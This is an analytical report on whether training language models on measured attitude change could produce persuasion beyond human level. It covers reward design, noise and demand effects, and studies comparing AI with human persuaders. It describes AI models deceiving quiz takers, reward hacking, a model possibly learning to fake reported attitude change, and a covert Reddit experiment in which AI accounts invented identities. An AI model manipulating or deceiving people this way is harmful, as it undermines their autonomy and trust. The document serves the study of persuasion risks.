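# Whether measured attitude change could train AI persuasion beyond human persuaders

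## What is a verifier, and why would persuasion need one?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or does by communicating with them. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well artificial intelligence (AI) does it. Usually they have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, discuss a contested question with a volunteer by text. The persuader is the person or AI trying to change someone's view, and the persuadee is the person who holds that view. Persuadees rate their agreement with a claim, usually from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The difference between the two ratings is the attitude change, and one point on the scale is a percentage point (pp).

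People disagree about how persuasive AI can become. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a 2023 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Others expect AI to surpass humans at mathematics and programming long before persuasion. Part of their reason is that, during training, a program can check a proof or run code, but no program can determine whether an argument is good.

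### Learning from human text

A language model is first trained to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The algorithm does this by lowering the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each word based on the words before it. Developers then do post-training, which is any later training that shapes how the model behaves. The simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, applies the same algorithm to example answers written by skilled people or a stronger model.

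The argument for a ceiling on AI persuasion starts with the limits of imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on post-training, gives the example of a model that should search again when its first results are thin. Developers can show it records of someone searching well, but a model that copies them perfectly will search only as well as that person, and more records of the same quality do not help. *Echo* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues more broadly that imitation can reproduce many human skills to a competent level but probably cannot, by itself, surpass people across many important tasks. A new theorem, for example, is not in the existing text for a model to copy. By the same reasoning, a model that learned from speeches, adverts and online arguments would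 argue about as well as the people who wrote them.

This ceiling is less solid than it looks. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointed out that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the page only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting them would have to factor each number, which is far harder. So training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement well past the level of the writers. Commenters on the essay disputed how much follows from this, and the argument seems to leave open how far any particular model will get.

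A model trained on sales transcripts could learn a great deal about customers by predicting their replies, perhaps more than any salesman knows. But when it predicts the salesman's lines, training rewards it for matching the words he used, including the ones that lost the sale. The model could therefore understand the people being persuaded better than humans do and still, without further training, argue like an ordinary persuader. Getting it to use that understanding would take a training signal that favours the lines that worked.

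### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Supervised fine-tuning raises log p(y) for an answer y that somebody else wrote. Basic reinforcement learning raises R(y) · log p(y), where the model wrote y itself and R(y) is the score, so a positive score makes that answer more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. This means nobody has to know beforehand how to produce a good answer, as long as there is a way to recognise one.

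A verifier is a procedure that scores an attempt cheaply, quickly and reliably enough to train on. Mathematics has a simple one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program reads it, rounds it if necessary and compares it with the known answer. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives the general formula for such a reward, which is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and −1 otherwise. If the known answer is 1/2 and the model ends on 0.5, it earns 1. If it ends on 0.6, it earns −1, regardless of its working.

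Software tests do the same job for code. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the verifier runs the function on lists whose correct order is already known and checks the results. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later revised), DeepSeek trained an early version of its model using only rule-based rewards like these, with no human-written examples of reasoning.

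Programs trained on a score have already surpassed people at some games. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, Go, chess and poker among the games in which reinforcement learning equalled or exceeded human play, and they note that AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, found strategies that changed how people play Go and chess. In mathematics, they cite AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

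The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, stated this pattern as a rule of thumb: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei names five properties that make this training easier.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
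4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the score is graded, so it can rank many solutions to one problem.

A maths problem with a known answer does well on every property except graded scoring, since an answer is either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging over many examples, which turns pass or fail into a rate. The properties matter because a network learns through many small adjustments, and a slow or noisy score allows fewer useful adjustments for the same time and money. Wei also notes that preparation can make a task easier to verify, such as writing the answer key or test cases in advance. Some tasks remain hard to verify. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet works can take years.

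### Why persuasion seemed to lack a verifier

A persuasive essay has no correct answer to check it against. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can establish what counts as correct. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes open-ended writing among these tasks, and Tadepalli classes persuasion as a "fuzzy" task rather than a checkable one.

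In such cases, developers can substitute a reward model, a second model trained to predict the score an output would receive. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to assign each answer a number r such that the chance of a person preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), the Bradley–Terry formula. Equal numbers give an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance.

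But relying on human raters limits the model again. *Aligning Autoresearch* argues that the preferences of non-experts cannot certify expert quality, let alone superhuman quality. A model trained hard on an imperfect reward also tends to exploit its flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. The standard example is answers that score well merely for being long. Silver and Sutton argue that expert raters impose a limit too, because a model will never learn to use a strategy if the raters cannot see why it is good.

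### Attitude change as the score

Persuasion has an advantage over essay-writing as a training task because the person it aims to affect can report the effect. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) proposed using such reports as a training signal by paying people to chat with an AI and then state their opinions. Barnes estimated that at $20 an hour and ten minutes a chat, $100 million would buy 30 million conversations.

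Measuring attitude change differs from asking human raters to judge arguments. Silver and Sutton illustrate the distinction with a cake. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it, and the expert's knowledge limits what a model can learn. Someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence. Attitude scores also report consequences. A persuadee whose score goes from 30 to 45 has not graded the persuader's rhetoric and may not know which sentence caused the change, so a poor judge of arguments can still supply a usable score.

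Measured attitude change has only some of Wei's properties. The score is graded by construction, and it is objective in a narrow sense, because everyone can agree that a rating rose by 15 points, whatever they think of the argument or its truth. It also scales with money, since many persuadees can talk at once. But it is slow to collect. In the experiments on political questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The score is also noisy, because ratings drift for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Preparation helps less than it does in mathematics, where one answer key can check any number of attempts, because a persuadee whose view has moved cannot hear a different argument fresh.

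A reward model trained on measured attitude change instead of raters' preferences can avoid this delay, because it can score a candidate reply without waiting for a person. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict how much a persuadee's belief would change at each turn. Barnes's budget would pay for more than five hundred times as many conversations. But a reward model only predicts attitude change, and its predictions are likely to be worst for arguments unlike any in its data, which are the ones a persuasion model would have to find to surpass human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because transcripts with outcomes attached could help someone train such a model.

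### The argument and its weak points

Put together, the case for superhuman persuasion through training has this form:

1. Researchers can check a persuader's success by asking persuadees what they think before and after.
2. Training on a checkable score can take a model past the human level.
3. Human minds leave room for better persuasion than people now achieve.
4. Therefore training on measured attitude change can produce AI that out-persuades people.

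Barnes, who proposed the signal, had reservations about premise 1. An opinion given right after a chat shows only a short-term effect, and what people say they believe may differ from what they actually believe. Follow-up surveys would help, but they would make an already slow score slower to collect. If ratings don't match beliefs, training would produce a model that is very good at changing ratings, but not necessarily at changing beliefs.

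The evidence for premise 2 comes mostly from games and formal mathematics, where the verifier is exact. Silver and Sutton concede that the systems behind the victories in games did not carry over to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards, though they expect newer agents to handle such problems. Some tasks also leave no room for superhuman performance, however much training is done. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a careful human. The argument needs premise 3 to rule out that persuasion is such a task.

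*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, defends premise 3 by citing Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte, as well as users who have ruined their own lives under the influence of an AI companion. Barnes similarly treats the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time and information about their target, as a lower bound on what is possible. These examples show that it is possible to be far more persuasive than an ordinary person. They are much weaker evidence that AI could surpass the most gifted human persuaders, because those persuaders are the examples. Barnes gave only a 15% chance that "highly competent persuasion" would arrive at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, and called the numbers "very made-up". Barnes also set a high bar for such persuasion, requiring that a person who knows the AI may be lying have about an even chance of coming away trusting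 it more than other sources.

The main counterargument is evolutionary. Barnes suggests that our ancestors faced strong selection both for manipulating others and for resisting manipulation, so few easy improvements should remain. A commenter on the forum essay adds that mathematics mattered far less to reproduction. People may therefore be harder to beat at persuasion than at mathematics. If so, the best human persuaders may already be near the limit of persuasive ability.

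This seems a good reason to doubt that any trick of wording works on nearly everyone. It is a weaker reason to doubt advantages that our ancestors never encountered. Evolution shaped people to deal with speakers who talk at human speed and know only what one human can know, and a chatbot has neither limit. Barnes makes the related point that one-to-one attention is scarce when humans have to provide it, while AI can provide as much as people will sit through.

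### Three senses of "beyond human persuaders"

Whether the evolutionary objection matters depends on what an AI has to beat. The easiest standard is to produce more attitude change than a typical untrained person given the same task. A harder one is to beat the best experts when they have time to prepare and money at stake. The hardest is to beat experts on equal terms, with messages no longer than theirs and sent no faster.

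Hackenburg and colleagues tested all of these with commercial models that they prompted, but did not train, to persuade. The AI beat randomly recruited online workers by 8.2 percentage points (pp) and elite competitive debaters by 4.6 pp, although the researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than those tested. With no limits on length or speed, the AI averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching was 0.0 pp (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

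So in text conversations AI passed ordinary people and expert debaters before anyone had to train it on attitude scores. On equal terms it only tied. The tie is roughly what the evolutionary objection would predict, but it is also consistent with models having learned to argue from human text without any practice at persuading. Training on attitude change might help distinguish these explanations, if it produced a model that still won at 50 words a message. The equal-terms comparison matters less for elections or fraud, since a campaign or a swindler has no reason to slow the AI down.

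## How is attitude change measured, and how reliable is one reading?

The comparisons between AI and debaters, including the tie at 50 words a message, all rest on the same kind of experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and the later study by Hackenburg and colleagues follow nearly the same plan:

1. Recruitment: the researchers hire adults through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour. A short screening task removes people who would not engage with a conversation.
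2. First rating: each person gets one political issue and rates their agreement with three statements about it, from 0 to 100. The average of the three is their starting attitude.
3. Random assignment: software sends each person, by chance, to a persuader or to the control group.
4. Conversation: the persuader argues for a set position by text for two to ten turns, where a turn is one message from each side. The persuadee can stop after two.
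5. Second rating: straight afterwards, the person rates the same three statements again.

The control group follows the same procedure but doesn't talk to a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues had control participants chat with GPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that they spent their time in a similar way to the people who talked to a persuader. In an example from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a control participant rates the claim that social media make people stupid, discusses whether dogs are better than cats, and then rates the first claim again.

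In each study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 3.5% to 5% of participants quit after assignment but before the second rating, which can bias the result. If a persuader annoys some people into leaving, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group would have. The dropout rate differed between groups in two of the four studies, so the researchers recalculated AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about who had left. It stayed above zero.

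### From ratings to a treatment effect

The treatment effect is a difference between two averages:

effect = (mean second rating of people who met the persuader) − (mean second rating of the control group)

How far persuadees moved can overstate persuasion, because their ratings also move for other reasons. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, the persuader argued for the claim if a person's first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Suppose someone who usually sits at 50 clicks 60 on a whim. The persuader argues against the claim, the person drifts back to 50, and the persuader seems to have won 10 points. The control group drifts back in the same way, so subtracting its average change removes the error.

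Because chance decides who meets the persuader, the two groups start out alike on average, and the formula works without the first rating. Researchers use the first rating anyway, to gain precision. People begin far apart. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, first ratings had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 to 26 points. An effect of a few points is hard to see against that. So researchers fit an equation of this form:

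second rating = a + b × (first rating) + τ × (1 if the person met the persuader, 0 if not) + error

Here τ is the treatment effect, and the error contains only the part of the second rating that the first does not predict. Hackenburg and colleagues add terms for the issue, the number of conversations the person had already had, and each persuader and persuadee.

Prior information about participants can greatly reduce the number of people a study needs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a plan to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations with 90% probability. The plan assumed that prior information would explain half the variance in the outcome, and used simulations to set a target of 500 people in each group. Without that information, the study would have needed nearly twice as many.

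### Why nobody can see the effect on one person

The persuadee whose score went from 30 to 45 might have reached 37 after a neutral chat about dogs and cats, in which case the persuader's effect on her was 8 points, not 15. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her rating after the persuader and Y(0) is the rating she would have given without one. An experiment can observe only one of these ratings for any person. Giving her the neutral chat afterwards does not help, because she has already heard the arguments. With random assignment, the control group's average can stand in for the missing Y(0) values. This gives an estimate of the average effect for a group, but not of the effect on an individual.

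The missing number matters more because people's ratings drift even when nobody is trying to persuade them. For example, if the drift followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, about three people in ten would rise by 5 points or more, and about one in fifteen would rise by 15 or more.

Persuasion adds more spread because people react so differently to it. Moore and colleagues asked for a rating after every message from the persuader and found that about half of people barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early and then drifted partway back. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recorded 1,035 conversations in which people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in most conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim. The median change in belief was near zero, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. A group's average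 effect may therefore be 10 points even though hardly anyone in it moved by about that much.

Attitude scores vary from person to person, mostly for reasons unrelated to the persuader's skill, whereas a proof checker gives the same verdict every time it checks the same proof.

### How many people it takes to compare two persuaders

Averaging over many people removes the noise, and a standard formula gives the number required. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and each group has n people, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference δ reliably, δ should be about 2.8 times that standard error. The 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84: the first number limits false alarms to 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. Solving for n gives

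n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² people per group.

We assume σ = 20 points, slightly less than the 22 that Shen and colleagues reported. Adjusting for the first rating might lower their figure a little.

| True difference between two persuaders | Chance that the better one gets the higher score from one persuadee each (σ = 20) | People per group if σ = 20 | People per group if σ = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
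| 5 points | 57% | 250 | 300 |
| 2 points | 53% | 1,570 | 1,900 |
| 1 point | 51% | 6,270 | 7,590 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Hackenburg and colleagues paid £12 an hour, and the median conversation in their experiments lasted 14 minutes. At that pay and length, paying two groups only for their time talking would cost about £9,000 to detect a 2-point difference and £35,000 to detect a 1-point difference. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each kind of human persuader, which by this formula is enough to detect a gap of about 2.5 points. That is more than enough to detect a lead of 4.6 points over debaters, but too few to show that the tie on equal terms was exact. The confidence interval for the tie (−1.7 to +1.6) includes a one-point advantage for either side.

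One cheaper way to get the same precision is to average over several issues. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had each of 835 participants read texts on ten issues and averaged the ten changes into one score, so that an unusual result on one issue counted for less.

Training also tolerates more noise than testing does. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model slightly after each batch of scores, without first establishing that one reply beats another, and random errors tend to cancel over many batches. But noise still slows learning, and when the remaining improvements are worth a point or less, the reward is mostly random error. The table applies to testing. It shows what it takes to prove that a new version of a persuader is better, which a developer would want to do occasionally.

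### Demand effects

Averaging removes only random errors. An error that pushes every rating in the persuader's direction would be a worse problem. The main candidate is a demand effect, in which participants guess what answer the researchers hope for and give it. Someone who has just heard the case for higher taxes for ten minutes, and is then asked the same question about taxes again, can easily guess which answer that is.

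The control group does not remove this error. Its members talked about something unrelated and have no hint of what answer would please, so only people who spoke with the persuader adjust their answers to be agreeable, and that adjustment counts as persuasion. When researchers compare two persuaders directly, most of the error should cancel, unless one persuader is more likeable or more obvious about its aim. That exception would be a problem in training, because a model rewarded for higher ratings gains as much from making people want to be agreeable as from changing their minds.

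Participants may report attitude change because they think the researchers want it, which is called a demand effect. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) traces the idea to Orne in 1962 and cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion. If participants were mainly trying to please the researchers, disclosure should have made the chatbot more persuasive. But people who read a warning may think the researchers want them to resist.

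Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and argue that an effect lasting so long is hard to explain as a demand effect, meaning people telling researchers what they want to hear. This seems right about the part that lasted. But AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the 11 points that disappeared could have been real persuasion that faded, politeness, or both. The evidence suggests that demand effects do not account for most of the measured change in ordinary experiments. However, none of it comes from a model trained for thousands of rounds on the ratings, and such a model could have learned to get people to report attitude change that hadn't happened.

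### Other ways to score a persuader

An alternative is to ask people how persuasive an argument is. OpenAI did this in its ChangeMyView evaluation, named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A poster who is persuaded awards the successful reply a "delta". For the tests in its *o3 mini system card*, OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models reply to the same posts, and paid human evaluators to rate replies from 1 to 5, gathering 3,000 ratings.

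A model's percentile is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from it gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and OpenAI reserved the word "superhuman" for scores well above the 95th. OpenAI rated o3-mini a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025, it moved persuasion out of the framework it uses to track severe risks, as described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

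These ratings are quicker to collect than measurements of attitude change, but they measure something else. The evaluators did not hold the opinions in question, so no reply could change their minds as the poster had asked. Silver and Sutton compare this kind of judgment to rating a cake from its recipe without eating it. A percentile also depends on which human replies are in the pool. It doesn't measure how large the wins are, so a model whose replies narrowly beat 90% of human replies gets the same score as one whose replies beat them easily.

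Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that rated persuasiveness may overstate real persuasion, partly because people give answers that look good. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the persuasiveness of each of their conversations from 1 to 5, and the scores were only weakly related to how much people's beliefs had changed (a rank correlation of 0.137, where 1 would be a perfect match). Human raters might predict belief change better.

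Laboratory tests may also understate how persuasive a model is. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that an OpenAI test put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile, but when researchers in Zurich secretly posted its replies on the real forum, it reached about the 98th percentile at changing posters' minds. Linch takes this gap as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. But the Zurich accounts used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, so lying may explain as much of the gap as the difference in scoring does.

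Quiz answers are closer to a checkable outcome. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a persuader tries to steer someone towards a particular answer, and the score is how often the person gives it. Each participant answered ten questions, giving ten readings. The questions have correct answers, so researchers can also see whether the persuader led people towards or away from the truth. The drawback is that most people have no stake in a quiz answer and give one up much more easily than a political view.

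Other researchers measure what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments that recorded whether participants signed a petition, whether they donated part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4, and how long they continued a dull clicking task that earned an organisation £0.03 per click. Participants must then give up money or make an effort to please the researchers, which is an advantage over asking for their opinions. Measuring actions is also useful because attitudes and actions do not always change together.

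Actions are noisier measures than attitude scores. A signature is yes or no, and if about half of people sign, detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in the share who sign takes about 9,800 people per group. That is about six times as many as it takes to detect a 2-point difference in an attitude score with σ = 20. So an action is a better score only if persuaders differ more in the actions they produce than in the attitude change they produce.

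### The five properties of a verifier

Wei's first property is objective truth, which measured attitude change has for groups but not for individuals. Under random assignment, anyone can check a persuader's average effect on a given population by repeating the experiment. The effect on one persuadee also exists, but nobody can observe it, and a training algorithm has to score individual conversations.

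The score is slow to collect. Asking for a rating after every message, as Moore and colleagues did, shortens the wait to a single turn and shows when in the conversation the person's attitude changed. Repeated ratings may also change the conversation, since people who keep stating a number might start to defend it.

Attitude change can be measured at large scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports on almost 77,000 participants tested in just over five months. But the supply of participants is limited. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many as Prolific's pool, their schedule and their budget would allow, which produced fewer than 19,000 conversations, compared with AlphaProof's hundred million proofs.

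The best property of attitude change as a reward is that it is graded, so it can rank two persuaders who both succeeded. But the scale is bounded, so a persuadee who starts at 95 can move only 5 points towards agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who were initially fairly favourable. Training would have to adjust for starting attitudes, or the persuader would earn more for being matched with opponents than for arguing well.

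The score's clearest weakness is noise. With one persuadee each, the better of two persuaders 2 points apart comes out ahead only 53% of the time. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations can average out much of this noise, because it learns what tends to work across many people, but it can't average out a demand effect. If people reliably give higher ratings to a persuader they want to please, the reward model will learn to reward that too.

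## How did AI compare with human persuaders in studies from 2023 to 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers compared language models with human persuaders in written messages, live debates, a quiz and an online forum. Except in one case, on the forum, the models had not been trained to persuade, so the results show roughly how persuasive a model would be at the start of training on measured attitude change. They also help test the claim that a model trained on human writing should argue about as well as the people who wrote it.

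### Written messages

Early comparisons used a single short message. Bai and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write arguments about policy and compared their effect with that of human-written arguments. Hölbling and colleagues list 600 participants for the GPT-3 comparison and 1,008 for GPT-3.5. Each message had fewer than 200 words, and participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. According to *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), the AI's messages in this study could change attitudes on issues such as smoking and gun control as much as the human ones.

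Finding parity in samples of this size doesn't rule out a real gap. If half of each sample read AI messages and ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, the sample-size formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.6 points with 600 participants, or 3.5 points with 1,008. Bai and colleagues would probably have missed a 2-point gap between GPT-3 and the human writers.

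Durmus and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared several generations of models with human writers in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Schoenegger and colleagues cite this research as evidence that each new generation persuades better than the last, and Linch describes Claude 3 as roughly level with the humans. If models learn to persuade by imitating human text, they should improve until they write about as persuasively as people. But the results would have looked the same if the models were on their way past the human level and Anthropic happened to test them as they reached it.

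### Live debates with GPT-4

A single message leaves out most of what a persuader does in conversation, such as answering objections. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) tested persuasion in conversation. Participants debated political questions online with either GPT-4 or another person, and rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after. In some debates, the persuader also received personal facts about their opponent, such as age, gender and political leaning.

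People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

The 81.7% increase that Salvi and colleagues reported is in the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Schoenegger and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a rise in probability. If 30% of people moved towards a human debater, the odds would be 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Raising the odds by 81.7% gives 0.78, which is a probability of 44%. Raising the probability by 81.7% would take it from 30% to 55%.

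The sample was also small. Hölbling and colleagues list 300 participants for the comparison with personal facts and another 300 for the one without. If half of each 300 debated GPT-4, the study could reliably detect its lead only if that lead was at least about a third of a standard deviation, or 6 to 7 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20. The debates without personal facts are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 was no better than a person, and weak evidence that the facts made the difference, since GPT-4 could have had a moderate advantage in both versions that was statistically significant in only one. Larger experiments have since tested tailoring directly.

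### Paid persuaders and a quiz

Schoenegger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments paid human persuaders nothing extra, or as little as $0.50 per success. This may make humans look less persuasive than they are, because a flat fee gives them little reason to try hard. On 10 February 2025, Schoenegger and colleagues ran a quiz with 1,242 people in the United States, some as persuaders and most as quiz takers. Everyone earned £5, and to address the incentive problem, they gave another £10 to the most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders.

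Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were trivia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, for example by asking whether the Incan civilisation or the non-existent "Shiamesh" one lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, two fifths chatted with a human persuader about each question, and two fifths chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, software secretly assigned the persuader to push either the right answer or the wrong one. For forecasts, the recent trend counted as the right answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the partner's advice might not be helpful.

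Schoenegger and colleagues scored persuaders by compliance, the share of answers that went the way the persuader wanted:

| Direction of persuasion | Human persuaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Towards the wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Both together | 59.9% | 67.5% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |

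Software chose at random which answer each persuader argued for, so a quiz taker with no persuader would pick that answer about 50% of the time. Human persuaders raised that rate by about 10 percentage points and Claude by about 17.5.

On a second measure, accuracy, people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Honest persuasion raised accuracy by 7.8 points when the persuader was human and 12.2 points when it was Claude. Dishonest persuasion lowered it by 7.8 points when the persuader was human and 15.1 points, about twice as much, when it was Claude.

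Claude's lead at honest persuasion is less secure than its lead at deception. When Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers got right, the lead at honest persuasion shrank to 2.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.11), while the lead at deception stayed near 10 points. If the lead at honest persuasion had been small only because most people already knew the right answers, dropping the easy questions should have increased it.

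The humans also may not have tried very hard, despite the bonus. The researchers analysed 9,027 messages from Claude, averaging 29 words, and 3,538 from humans, averaging 13. With about 350 quiz takers in each group, that is roughly 75 words a question from Claude and 13 from a human. The instructions asked for at least two messages a question, but the human persuaders averaged about one in this cleaned data. A prize for only the best persuaders gives little incentive to anyone who doubts they will be among them. The quiz therefore shows that Claude beat lightly motivated online workers, but because Claude wrote nearly six times as much, it can't separate skill from volume. Hackenburg and colleagues separated the two in their 2026 contest with expert debaters.

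Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. The human persuaders' success stayed flat. Perhaps quiz takers learned that Claude, though fluent, was sometimes wrong, since about 91% of those paired with it correctly guessed that it was an AI. Whatever the cause, a score from one short exchange would overstate how well Claude persuades someone who has already dealt with it several times. A developer training on such scores would have to decide whether to reward persuasion in a first exchange or after several.

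### The covert test on Reddit

Everyone in these experiments knew that researchers were studying them. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a University of Zurich study, tested AI persuasion on people who had not been told. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used accounts that passed as human to post AI-written replies under 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum whose members award a delta to a reply that changes their mind.

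Software assigned each post at random to one of three approaches. In the generic approach, the models received only the post. In the personalized approach, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" approach, the researchers generated replies with a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on comments that had earned a delta.

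For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies. A language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted on the forum after a delay of about 15 minutes. This is a form of best-of-k selection, in which a system generates k candidates and sends the one that a judge rates highest, without changing the model that writes them. A reward model trained on measured attitude change would be a more direct way to choose than the ordinary language model used here.

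| Source of the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% (13 to 25) | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 16.8% (12 to 23) | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% (5 to 14) | 88th | 75th |
| Human comments | 2.7% (2 to 3) | – | – |

The experts were users who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year and had already earned at least 30 deltas. Comparing the AI with them is fairer than comparing it with all comments, since many forum users reply without much effort. In this comparison, the generic AI did better than nearly all of the experts.

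Unlike OpenAI's paid raters, the people who award deltas are unpaid and hold the opinions being challenged. But these posters have asked strangers to change their minds, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people.

The size of AI's lead is uncertain. The researchers randomised posts among the three AI approaches but not between AI and humans, who choose which posts to answer. They also discarded the 583 of 1,061 posts (55%) that users later deleted. If people deleted posts more often after an argument they disliked, the remaining posts would overstate the AI's success. The 478 remaining posts amount to about 160 for each approach, so the 18% comes from fewer than 30 deltas. The gap of 1.2 points between the personalized and generic approaches could easily be due to chance.

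The community-aligned result is the most relevant to training because it is the only case in this group of studies where researchers trained the persuader. They had a forum's arguments and a record of which ones had worked, and they used supervised fine-tuning to make GPT-4o write like the successful ones. The fine-tuned model earned deltas about half as often as models without this training. It still earned them more often than the average human comment, as one would expect of a model trained to copy only successful comments.

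This fits the argument that imitation pulls a model towards the level of the people it imitates, even if they are good persuaders. It isn't a clean test, because the other two approaches could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o. It also doesn't show what would have happened with reinforcement learning on deltas, which would not have tied the model to human comments.

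The experiment was an ethical failure. The posters did not agree to take part, and they did not know that a program was using their post history to guess their ethnicity and politics. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after it ended. A researcher read every reply before it was posted, to keep out harmful or unethical content. But Linch recounts that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, so some posters may have changed their minds because of invented experiences.

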